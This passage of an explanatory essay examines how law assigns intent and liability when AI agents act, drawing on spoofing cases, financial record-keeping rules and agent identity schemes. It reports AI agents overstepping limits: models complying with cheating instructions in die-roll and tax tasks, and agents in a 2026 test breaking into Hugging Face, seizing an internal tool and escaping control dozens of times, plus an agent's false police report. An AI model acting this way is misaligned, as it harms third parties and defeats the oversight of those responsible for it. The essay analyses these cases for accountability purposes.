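Ripple held that no single item had to prove intent, because the jury could rely on all of them together. But at oral argument the judge had pointed to Park's testimony as critical, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017). Lawyers told Law360 that the word "decoy" had probably made a stronger impression on jurors than any account of the algorithm.

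The fill rates showed what happened to the orders, and the code showed that somebody had planned it. Park's account connected the plan to Coscia and explained its purpose. With an AI agent, the planning might not be visible in any code. A trader could tell an agent to make money in copper, and the agent could come up with the decoy trick by itself. The fill rates might look exactly like Coscia's, although nobody had written a cancellation rule or asked for a decoy. The case against the trader would then depend on what they learned about the method and whether they let it run.

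### The failed case against Jitesh Thakkar

Park was a witness, but in a similar case prosecutors charged the programmer. Jitesh Thakkar ran a software company near Chicago and built a trading program for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing. The program could keep moving an order to the back of the queue at its price, so other traders were unlikely to trade against it. In 2018, prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiring with Sarao and aiding his spoofing.

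Sarao testified for the prosecution, but in 2019 the judge threw out the conspiracy charge for lack of evidence that the two men had agreed to break the law. The jury could not reach a verdict on the remaining charges, and the prosecutors dropped the case.

The back-of-the-queue function and Coscia's cancellation rules are similar pieces of engineering, but they were meant to prove the intent of people in different roles. Coscia made the request in his case, while Thakkar received one from Sarao. A request is good evidence of the purpose of the person who makes it. It is much weaker evidence against the person who receives it, who may know what a function does without knowing what the customer will use it for. The prosecutors needed to show that Thakkar understood Sarao's plan and meant to help, and a specification alone doesn't show that.

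A developer of AI agents usually has less contact with each customer than Thakkar had, since it sells the same product to millions of people and reads few of their instructions. A log of one user's criminal request is therefore weak evidence of the developer's intent. It would be stronger evidence if the developer's staff had flagged that request, or many like it, before the harm occurred.

### The die-roll experiments

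Coscia had to explain what he wanted in some detail, because Park could not have written the program otherwise. A user of an AI agent can often leave out the details. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can leave them out.

They used a standard task for measuring dishonesty. A participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, and the report determines the pay: one US cent for a one, up to six cents for a six. Each participant reported ten rolls. The first study had 597 participants, whom the researchers assigned at random to one of four conditions:

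- In the control condition, participants reported the rolls themselves.
- In the rule-based condition, they told a machine which number to report for each of the six possible rolls.
- In the supervised-learning condition, they chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine on: one honest, one that always reported a six, and one that cheated now and then.
- In the goal-based condition, they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", with five notches in between.

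About 95% of participants were honest when they reported for themselves. The share fell to about 75% with written rules, about 50% with training examples, and about 15% with the dial. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for the roughly half who delegated were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's wish to see themselves as honest. That is difficult for someone who writes a rule such as "when I roll a one, report a six", and easier for someone who turns a dial towards profit and never has to spell out the lie. This can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points in the rule-based condition, where participants had to spell it out. The researchers had not expected that drop. The stakes were also small, at most 60 cents for the ten rolls, and people may behave differently when they could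 lose a job or go to prison.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine, which is closer to how people use AI agents today. By the participants' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, close to the rate with written rules and far below the rate with the dial. There was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. So being able to write vaguely did not, by itself, lead to as much dishonesty as the dial did.

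The text of the prompt may therefore be the wrong place to look for intent. Agents also receive targets, scores and settings, such as a slider for how aggressively to negotiate or a bonus for each closed sale. In the experiments, people hid dishonest wishes in these controls much more often than in sentences. A record that includes every prompt but omits these controls would miss those wishes.

### What a vague instruction proves

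Some people wrote vague instructions. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad", with a smiley. Most readers can guess what this person hoped for, but it would be hard to prove because the participant had first told the agent to behave well.

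Readers and writers can disagree about how many instructions ask for cheating. When Köbis and colleagues asked other people to classify the instructions in the third study, those raters counted 40% as requests for some cheating, while the writers admitted to 25%. Nearly all of the gap came from requests for partial cheating. The writers may have been ashamed, or the raters may have read guilt into clumsy phrasing. A judge or juror reading a log is in the same position as the raters, but usually also knows that harm followed.

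One way to think about the problem is to ask how much more often a guilty author would write these words than an innocent one. In the usual form of Bayes' rule,

odds of intent after reading = odds before × (chance a guilty author writes this ÷ chance an innocent author writes this).

Vague phrases in an instruction prove little about intent because honest people often use them too. Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds from the other evidence are 1 to 9, or 10%, that the shop owner wanted the agent to ignore the spending cap. If 30% of owners who want that would write "whatever it takes", and so would 20% of owners who don't, the phrase raises the odds only to 1 to 6, or about 14%. If 20% of owners who want the cap ignored would write "never mind the limit", but only 1% of the others would, that phrase raises the odds to 20 to 9, or about 69%.

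The experiments could treat the dial as a measure of cheating only because the game offered no honest way to earn more than the true rolls paid. Anyone who turned the dial towards profit was therefore asking for false reports. But a business that tells its agent to maximise profit has many lawful ways to do it. That goal becomes evidence of wrongdoing when the record also shows that whoever set it knew no lawful way remained, for example because the agent had already reported that no stand was available within the budget.

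The principal's later actions can also settle what a vague instruction meant. If the smiling participant had seen that the first five reports were all sixes and let the other five run, the ambiguity in the sentence about not being too sad would hardly matter.

Vague instructions are more dangerous when given to machines, because a human assistant is more likely to balk. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% in a die-roll task and 60% in a task that involved under-reporting income for tax. Those models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well out of date, so the percentages may not hold for current agents. Whatever the exact rates, an assistant who asks "do you really want me to lie?" forces the principal to back down or ask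 for the lie outright, and can testify about the answer. An agent that complies without asking produces no such exchange. The researchers note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, though this is true only if someone keeps the records.

### "Obey the law" beside a target that rewards breaking it

A principal can also deliberately write instructions that look innocent. Many companies put a line such as "comply with all applicable laws" into the standing instructions of every agent. The line takes no effort to add, and a company may later offer it as proof that it never wanted the harm.

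Suppose a delivery company tells a scheduling agent to respect speed limits and also to fit 30 deliveries into each driver's shift. A driver can make only 22 at legal speeds, so the agent cannot follow both instructions, and only the delivery target affects its score. If its schedules require speeding and a driver injures a pedestrian, the company's lawyers will cite the instruction to respect speed limits, and the pedestrian's lawyers will cite the delivery target.

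In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the purchasing agent of a hotel in Portland, Oregon, had joined an illegal boycott of suppliers, against company policy and his superiors' instructions. The appeals court still upheld the company's conviction, reasoning that a company can't clear itself by giving general instructions unless it also enforces them in proportion to the obvious risk. The case concerned antitrust law and a human employee, so it doesn't settle cases where the purchasing agent is software, but its reasoning is easy to extend to them.

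Köbis and colleagues also tested whether such lines work by adding warnings to the instructions for full cheating in the die-roll task. One warning was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity, another specifically mentioned inaccurate die-roll reports, and the third prohibited misreporting under any circumstances. The prohibition worked best, especially when it was at the end of the user's message instead of in the system prompt. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, mostly stopped cheating after any of the warnings, but the warnings had less effect on the three newer models. Most boilerplate amounts to a broad appeal to good conduct in the system prompt, which was not the most effective protection even in this simple game.

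A boilerplate sentence is weak evidence about its author by itself, since careful and careless companies both use it. It gains weight if the author made it specific to the task, backed it with a check in the software, and had somebody look at the results. It can also count against the author. If the delivery company's tests had shown that the agent scheduled 30 deliveries despite the sentence about speed limits, and the company kept that sentence as its only safeguard, the record would show that it knew of the risk and carried on. That is recklessness, and the sentence would help to prove it because it shows that the company had the law in mind.

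### The hacking-law dispute

The question of whose intent counts became urgent in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization. Under the Justice Department policy that Johnson quotes, prosecutors must be ready to show that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorized.

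Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that anyone could replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the incident. The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

The comparison between an agent and an employee is powerful, but it assumes that the agent has a mind, which is in dispute. American law generally attributes an employee's crimes to the company if the employee committed them on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. According to a complaint summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), some of the agents' reasoning described what they were doing as "out of scope and unethical". Such a note from an employee would be very damaging to the company, but a model's note is only text,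 and the company knew what it said only if a person there read it in time.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that, in the same testimony, Ohm said criminal law had a place but the need to prove intent could limit hacking statutes, because legislators had written that standard for human perpetrators. Ohm looked more to consumer protection law and state tort law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) adds that Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability where agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

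Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's computer-crime cybersecurity unit, is more doubtful about the CFAA. He told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". He was not sure that amending it would help, because such laws are supposed to apply equally to all technologies.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, argues that only the first company whose agents broke into someone's systems could say it had no idea they might. After the second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju argues, a company that runs the same kind of test knows what its agents can do.

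If each of *n* agents independently has a probability *p* of breaking into an outside system, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a made-up *p* of one in 1,000 and 10,000 agents, the result is 99.995%, which sounds like practical certainty.

But courts have usually resisted that step. A company that builds skyscrapers can be nearly sure that some worker will get hurt over the years, yet nobody says it knowingly injures its workers. The American Law Institute's restatement of tort law therefore limits this sort of knowledge to harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group in one place. Knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that these agents are now inside Hugging Face, so Kajunju's argument seems stronger as a case for recklessness. The CFAA punishes some damage that a hacker causes recklessly, but the hacker must still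 have accessed the computer intentionally, so recklessness alone is not enough.

### LASST v. OpenAI and the later suits

A legal nonprofit has tried to avoid the federal problem by using a California statute. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the company broke the state's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system "or causes [it] to be accessed". The quoted words help LASST because a company can cause access through software.

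LASST also relies on section 1714.46, which bars defendants in California from blaming an AI's autonomy, but it must still prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". The section covers harm to the plaintiff, which here is LASST, not Hugging Face. LASST claims it was injured because its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar injury in a 2023 case brought by a medical association, but whether the AI "caused" LASST's lost hours is open to argument.

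The strongest evidence of knowledge in Bot Mutiny's summary is the timing of a shutdown and restart. LASST says that agents had taken over an internal software tool, and that OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 10 and 11 July. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the claim that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and failed to rein them in. But the shutdown could also mean that somebody tried to fix the problem and believed they had. Deciding between these readings would require knowing what the people who ordered the restart had been told. Internal messages between staff might contain that information, but no log of the agents' actions does.

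OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST asks for injunctions but no damages. One injunction would bar using agents to access other people's systems. The case is pending, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

Two broader suits followed in November. A group of nonprofits, with a LASST lawyer among their counsel, sued five AI developers. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists incidents at several companies, including an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. If Kajunju is right, each published incident makes it harder for every developer to claim surprise at the next one.

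California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The two verbs imply very different mental states. Ignoring a sign requires having seen it, which suggests recklessness, while missing one is at most negligent. The state can plead both because its claims, for unfair competition and public nuisance, don't depend on the intent that a hacking charge would require. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

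*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it was working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces. If so, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless, but labs can also be expected to foresee a problem they all face.

### Objective standards in place of intent

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two law professors at Yale, would avoid much of this argument. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) starts from the fact that many laws make liability depend on a mental state, while AI programs do not have intentions as people do. Unless the law changes, a company could escape such laws by handing the work to software. Ayres and Balkin would instead hold the people and companies behind the program liable under objective standards, which measure outward behaviour. A court could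 treat the program as though it intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts, or it could hold those people and companies to a standard of conduct, such as reasonable care.

If a trading agent discovered spoofing by itself, prosecutors applying the ordinary rule would look for a human who intended to cancel the orders and might find none. Under an objective rule, a regulator could infer the agent's "intent" from the trading data, as the jury partly did with Coscia. If the agent's large orders almost never filled and were canceled whenever its small orders filled, the regulator could tell that it was behaving like a spoofer without seeing the trader's instructions.

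If an AI trading agent breaks exchange rules, its instructions can help show who was at fault. If the trader asked only for lawful profits and the developer had advertised the agent as compliant with those rules, the developer looks like the one who failed to take reasonable care. If the trader had switched off a compliance filter, the trader looks at fault instead. What counts as reasonable care depends on the circumstances, and the record of instructions, settings and warnings is the main evidence of what those were. Even the legal fiction that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions requires some account of what information it had when it acted.

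Senator Josh Hawley's planned bill would face the same difficulty. As Roll Call describes it, the bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. If "reckless" means what it does in the Model Penal Code, a plaintiff must show that someone was aware of the risk. If it means only a serious departure from good practice, the plaintiff doesn't have to show awareness but still needs to know who designed or configured what.

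Objective standards make the exact words of an instruction less important. A court applying one can focus less on what the owner privately meant by "whatever it takes" and ask instead whether a sensible owner would have connected an agent with that instruction to an unlimited payment tool. This helps when the wording is vague, because the experiments suggest that readers will disagree about what it means.

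The drawback of an objective standard is that it treats people alike who behaved very differently. A trader who told an agent to act as a decoy and a trader who failed to check what a badly designed agent was doing might owe other traders the same compensation. Most people would still want only the first to go to prison, and a criminal court would need the instruction to tell the two apart.

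## How financial rules record who decided a trade

A customer whose shares have fallen may say that the broker bought them without asking, and the broker may answer that the customer ordered them over the phone. Securities regulators have dealt with such disputes for most of a century. American and European rules both require firms to record who decided on a trade, but differ in which facts firms must record.

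### The American order ticket

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises brokers. Its Rule 17a-3, reproduced in eCFR's *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires them to write a memorandum of every order or other instruction to buy or sell a security. Brokers call it an order ticket. They have to write one even if the trade never happens or the instruction passed only between the firm's own employees.

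The ticket begins with the terms of the order, such as buying 2,000 shares today at no more than 40 dollars each. If the customer changes or cancels the order, the ticket must show that too.

It then identifies the account, the employee responsible for it, and anyone else who entered or accepted the order for the customer. If the customer typed the order into an electronic system, a note saying so is enough. If a system has no space for a second name, the firm must produce a separate record of that name when a regulator asks.

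The ticket must show when the broker received the order, when the broker sent it for execution and, "to the extent feasible", when it was executed or cancelled. The gaps between these times can matter. Suppose a broker received a large order at 10:02, bought the same shares for a personal account at 10:05, and sent the customer's order at 10:09. These times show that the broker probably traded ahead of the customer.

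The item most relevant to AI agents is a mark showing that the broker used discretion, meaning authority from the customer to choose investments without asking first. *Books and Records*, guidance from FINRA, the industry body that polices American brokers, lists this mark among the things a ticket must show when a broker enters an order under that authority. A dishonest broker can leave it off, but has to do so before anyone knows whether the trade will lose money, when there is least reason to lie.

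A similar mark would have been useful in the trade-fair example. If the agent's software had blocked the signing of any contract until the log recorded whether the owner or the agent had chosen it, the log would contain an answer written before anyone regretted the sponsorship. But the agent would have to enter that answer itself and could get it wrong, so someone would still need to compare it with the owner's actual words.

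### The European decision-maker fields

The European Union asks firms more directly who made the decision. Investment firms report their trades to a national regulator under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, and a companion regulation, MiFIR. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), usually called RTS 22, lists 65 fields for these reports.

Fields 12 to 15 identify anyone who made the decision for the client under a power of representation, such as a relative or a portfolio manager. If an investment firm made it, these fields contain the firm's code instead of the employee's name. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm inside the firm responsible for the investment decision, meaning the choice of what to buy or sell. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm responsible for execution, which includes choosing the exchange and the conditions of the order.

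The regulation's stated reason is that a person or algorithm that makes either decision may be responsible for market abuse. The two decisions need separate fields because a fund manager can have an honest reason to buy a share while the algorithm placing the orders misleads other traders.

A firm must give each algorithm an identification code that is unique to its "set of code or trading strategy", use that identifier consistently, and never reuse it for something else. The identifier doesn't show who wrote the algorithm. Another EU regulation, on algorithmic trading, partly fills that gap by requiring firms to record each material change to their trading software, including its date, who made it and who approved it.

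This is a good model for standing instructions, but someone can change an AI agent's behaviour by rewriting a sentence in its system prompt, without touching the model or the software around it. An identifier that stayed the same after such a change would be misleading. A firm could reasonably treat a new prompt as a new trading strategy and assign it a new identifier, but the regulation predates such agents and doesn't address whether a new prompt counts as a new strategy.

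Fields 57 and 59 each hold only one decision-maker. When several people share an investment decision, or a person and an algorithm share the execution, the firm reports whichever was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance. Setting the criteria in advance stops the firm from choosing a junior employee or a program that is convenient to blame once an investigation has begun. But the report leaves out the other people and algorithms involved. That may be tolerable for a trade, but it is a serious loss with AI agents because the harms they cause often have several causes.

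These fields are still in force in 2026. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) consulted on changes to RTS 22 but decided in June 2025 not to propose any, according to RegAlert's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting* (2025). ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) recommends eventually merging several overlapping reporting systems into one. Until then, ESMA wants national regulators to stop following up on errors in a few optional fields, such as the short-sale flag, but the decision-maker fields are not among them.

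Britain copied the EU system and is now changing it. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Markets in Financial Instruments* (2026), a set of rules made in July, takes effect on 3 April 2028. From then, a trading venue must record the person or algorithm behind each order from a firm that has its own reporting duty. For orders from other members, the venue will record the algorithm if there was one and otherwise leave the field blank. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026) explains that venues will be able to enter a new code, NPEX, in transaction reports when a human made the decision but does not have to be identified. The FCA estimates in *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* that the reforms as a whole will save firms more than £100 million a year.

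So for some trades, the British records will identify the software but not the human. That may be enough to spot suspicious patterns, but the human's identity would be more useful for deciding who should pay.

### One order under both sets of rules

Suppose a customer, Maria Lindt, lets her broker invest for her. Paul Weiss, who manages her account, decides to buy 2,000 shares in a company at no more than 40 each. He gives the order to the firm's execution algorithm, which picks an exchange and buys all of them at 39.80.

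| Fact | American order ticket | European transaction report |
|---|---|---|
| What Weiss ordered | 2,000 shares, at no more than 40 | Not reported; only the 2,000 shares bought and the price of 39.80 (fields 30 and 33) |
| Whose money it was | Lindt's account | Lindt's identifier, name and date of birth (fields 7 and 9 to 11) |
| Who chose the shares | Discretion mark, with Weiss as the employee responsible for the account | The firm's code (field 12) and Weiss's personal identifier (field 57) |
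| Who chose how to buy them | No entry for the algorithm | The algorithm's code (field 59) |
| When | Receipt, sending and, where feasible, execution | Execution (field 28) |

If Lindt had phoned and asked for those shares herself, the American ticket would not have the discretion mark. In the European report, fields 12 and 57 would be empty, but field 59 would still hold the algorithm's code if the firm had chosen how to carry out the order. If Lindt had also specified the details, including the exchange, field 59 would hold "NORE". The EU guidance reproduced by Better Regulation requires an entry in field 59 in every report, so a decision by the client has its own code.

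Financial rules require an explicit entry when the client made the decision, because a blank field might also mean that someone forgot to fill it in. An agent's record should likewise include the entry "no instruction covered this step" where that is true. Otherwise, investigators can't tell an unprompted act from a gap in the log.

The American ticket better preserves what someone asked for, including orders that were never executed, while the European report is more exact about who or what made each decision. Someone investigating an AI agent would want both kinds of record, because they have to compare the request with the decision that followed.

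### How long the records last, and in what form

A companion SEC rule, 17a-4 (eCFR, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*), requires brokers to keep order tickets for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. Brokers must keep business communications, including internal memos and approvals, for the same period, along with powers of attorney and other evidence that a customer gave the broker discretion. They must keep daily records of trades for six years.

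These categories cover the order, the conversations about it and the authority for it. An investigator can check a discretion mark against the document in which the customer granted discretion. In the EU, firms keep their records for five years. ESMA's reform plan would keep that period, but firms would normally have to correct reports going back only three years instead of five.

Brokers who stored records electronically once had to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase, known as "write once, read many". Under amendments the SEC adopted in 2022, a firm may instead let people change a record if its system logs every modification and deletion, with the date, the time and, where applicable, the person responsible. The system must also keep enough information to recreate the original.

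If a clerk changes Weiss's limit from 40 to 45 the next morning, unalterable storage keeps the original ticket and adds the correction as a second record. With an audit trail, the ticket may read 45, but the system has to show that the clerk changed it and when, and it must be able to produce the version with 40. Under either method, the firm needs a backup or some equivalent, and automatic checks that it has stored everything completely and accurately.

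The audit trail is more convenient for systems that people use every day, but it requires trust in whoever administers the system. Tamper-evident storage tries to remove the need for that trust. Neither method helps if the ticket was false when Weiss first filled it in.

### Clocks and the Consolidated Audit Trail

An order may pass through several firms, and investigators can compare the firms' timestamps only if their clocks agree. The EU's current clock rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025). They have applied since 2 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ*. Trading venues and their members must synchronise their clocks to Coordinated Universal Time. They must also be able to identify the exact point at which their systems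 apply a timestamp and show that this point stays the same, and they must review the arrangement at least once a year.

The required clock accuracy depends on the activity. Venues where people trade by voice may have clocks that are off by up to one second, because several events are unlikely to happen within the same second. Services that publish trade data must keep theirs accurate to within one millisecond.

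American brokers' clocks may be off by up to 50 milliseconds for electronic orders, so when two brokers' records are less than 100 milliseconds apart, the timestamps alone don't show which event came first. In general, if each of two clocks may be wrong by up to *e*, their timestamps establish the order of events only when they differ by more than 2*e*.

Clocks in ordinary business systems can be much less accurate. In the trade-fair example, suppose the clocks on the mail server and the contract platform could each be wrong by up to 30 seconds. An email stamped 14:02:10 and a signature stamped 14:02:50 would not prove that the email arrived before the agent signed. The agent's log could prove it if the log numbered the steps in sequence.

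American regulators built the Consolidated Audit Trail to track orders across firms. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish their reconstruction of the crash, partly because they had to piece together data from many separate systems. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to create the audit trail, a single database to which brokers and exchanges now report each stage of an order.

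The reports are linked by shared numbers. Suppose Lindt's broker passes her order to a larger firm, which sends it to an exchange. The broker reports a new order under its own internal number, along with a code for her account. When it passes the order on, it reports that too, with a routing number. The larger firm reports accepting an order with the same routing number and gives it a new internal number. The database joins these reports into a chain by matching the routing numbers, the firms, the date and the stock. It links the exchange's reports in the same way. If a number doesn't match, the link fails and the firms have to correct their reports.

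This works without any firm seeing the whole chain, which is attractive for AI agents that hand parts of a job to one another. But the problem is easier in the stock market, where an order for 2,000 shares is still for 2,000 shares after three firms have handled it. A coordinating agent may turn "get us into the fair" into "secure a sponsorship" when it briefs another agent. An investigator could use matching numbers to see that the second message followed from the first, but would need the full text of both to find where the meaning changed.

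The database also shows how regulators can trace trades to a person while storing less personal data. Critics had long objected to keeping investors' personal details in one place, because it would be an obvious target for hackers. In February 2025 the SEC exempted firms from reporting individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth. Regulators can still use a coded identifier to group one person's trades, and ask the broker for a name when they need it.

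### Off-channel messages

All these records are incomplete if people give instructions through channels the firm doesn't record. In December 2021 JPMorgan's American brokerage arm agreed to pay $125 million to the SEC because employees had for years discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm had not preserved the messages. The bank paid another $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. Some of the managers who were supposed to enforce the firm's policy on messaging had also used these channels. The SEC did not receive these messages when it demanded documents in other investigations, because the firm didn't have them.

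By January 2025 the SEC had penalised more than 100 firms, for a total of more than $2 billion. Failing to keep messages was itself the violation, so the SEC usually didn't have to show that the missing ones concealed a fraud. That makes sense as deterrence, because if regulators had to prove what a lost message contained, the firms that lost the most messages would be the hardest to penalise.

Some people inside the SEC thought the campaign had gone too far. In September 2024, when the agency imposed no penalty on the investment bank Qatalyst Partners, which had reported its own lapses, commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda called for a rethink of the whole approach. A final round in January 2025 brought in about $63 million from 12 firms. Under new leadership, the SEC carried out no comparable sweep in the rest of that year. Enforcement changed more than the law did. In July 2026,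 Rule 17a-4 still required brokers to keep all communications relating to their business.

Instructions to AI agents are easier to record than instructions to human traders. A bank can't log what a trader reads on a private phone, but a model can act only on the text that its software passes to it, so the software can log every instruction, whichever app it came through. Off-channel instructions between people can still go unrecorded. If the shop owner phones an employee and says to forget the cap, and the employee types that into the agent, even a perfect log will show only that the employee gave the instruction.

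### What regulators say about AI agents

FINRA has gone into the most detail. Its annual oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, warns that AI agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user meant to authorise, and reason through so many steps that the outcome is hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing logs of prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used and when. These are suggestions, and FINRA's basic position is that its existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology.

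The SEC moved away from special rules for AI in June 2025, when it withdrew a 2023 proposal on brokers' use of predictive technology that would have added record-keeping duties. But its 2026 examination priorities include checks on how firms supervise their use of AI. CFTC staff said in December 2024 that the firms they oversee must meet their existing obligations whether or not they use AI.

In September 2025 the FCA likewise said it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies partly on existing rules that hold named senior managers responsible for particular areas of a firm. In January 2026 it opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail finance, including through agents that act for consumers.

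None of these documents states that every prompt is a business record, so firms have to work from the wording of older rules, which is easy in some cases. A message an agent sends to a customer is a communication by the firm. If Weiss types "buy 2,000 shares for Lindt" into an agent, that looks like an instruction to purchase a security, and Rule 17a-3 has no exception for instructions given to software.

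It is harder to say whether the rules cover a prompt asking an agent to summarise ten research reports, or the notes the agent writes to itself as it works. Rule 17a-4 refers to communications "received" and "sent", which suggests that another party is involved, and a prompt like this is closer to a calculation on a notepad. But if the agent then recommends a trade, the prompts and notes may be the best evidence of whether Weiss or the agent really chose it. A careful firm would keep them even if the rule doesn't require it, and FINRA's suggestion about logs also supports keeping them.

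### How an agent's instructions differ from orders

An order to buy shares has a few standard terms, most of which fit in a form, but an instruction to an AI agent such as "whatever it takes" does not. Finance also has free text, such as emails and chats, and the rules require firms to preserve it whole instead of coding it into fields. An agent's record could be divided in the same way. A form could hold the amounts, recipients and times of payments and signatures, while the instructions that led to them should stay in their original wording.

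Standard fields have limits in finance too. In the Coscia case, fields naming the trader and the program would not have shown that the large orders were decoys.

Licensing is a bigger difference. A broker that keeps poor records can be fined or lose its right to trade, whereas a shop owner with an AI purchasing agent has no licence and probably no compliance department. Britain's rules make the trading venue report trades for members that have no reporting duty of their own, and the company that hosts an agent could similarly keep the record for its small customers. However, the host may also be the agent's developer, and so a possible defendant, while a stock exchange is rarely a suspect in its members' trades.

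The comparison is weakest on identity. Brokers must verify their customers' identities before trading for them, and European reports identify companies by official codes and people by national identifiers. The form is designed on the assumption that whoever gives an order is entitled to do so, but there is no such assurance about the text that reaches an AI agent. In the trade-fair example, the agent read the organiser's email along with the owner's request, although the organiser was not anyone's customer.

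## Linking an agent's action to the person who authorised it

A business that receives an order from an AI agent often can't tell whose agent it is or whether anyone allowed it to buy, whereas a broker has to verify a customer's identity before trading. Engineers are trying to solve this problem with delegation credentials, which are signed digital tokens that record who authorised an agent, for what, within which limits and until when.

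### Digital signatures and access tokens

To sign a document digitally, a person needs two matching keys, which are long numbers. The person keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. The signing software computes a hash of the document, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character, and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document. If the shop owner signs a limit of 5,000 euros and somebody adds a zero, the check fails.

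A valid signature shows only that someone with access to the private key signed this exact text. That person could have been the key's owner or someone else using the owner's phone.

An access token lets an app act for a user without the user's password. A server issues the token after the user logs in and agrees, and the app presents it with each request. The server can restrict the token to certain acts and make it expire within minutes. OAuth 2.0 is the most common standard for this, and people use it when they let a calendar app read their email.

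Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. An API key, a fixed code that gives software access to an online service, can also be used by anyone who has it, and often lasts for years. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards institute, stresses that neither proves identity. One remedy is to tie a token to a private key, so that a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key.

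### Identifiers for agents

Establishing which agent had permission requires a way to tell agents apart. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance, which is roughly one user's session with the system. Thousands of people may use the same model on the same afternoon, and an attacker may have hijacked only one of those sessions. The paper compares the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and lets people look up its maintenance history.

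The ID would contain or link to other facts, such as the deployer's name, the system prompt, earlier incidents and the instance that created the agent. Suppose a user tells an agent to run an influence campaign, and it starts hundreds of other agents that each write to one person. If each agent's ID linked to its parent, an investigator could trace a single message back to the user's session. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a similar scheme, in which every sub-agent has its own ID and a verifiable link to the agent that started it.

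An ID is of little use if anyone can copy it. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks. First, someone could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, which ordinary encrypted connections prevent. Second, someone could invent an ID and claim that a well-known deployer issued it, so the deployer should sign its IDs. Third, someone could attach a genuine ID to a different agent. To prevent that, the deployer has to bind the ID to what the agent sends, for example by signing each message together with the ID.

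Engineers have not settled what an AI agent's identifier should refer to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports on a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Participants discussed how OAuth's existing identifiers only loosely distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. The meeting also had a session on tracing delegation between agents.

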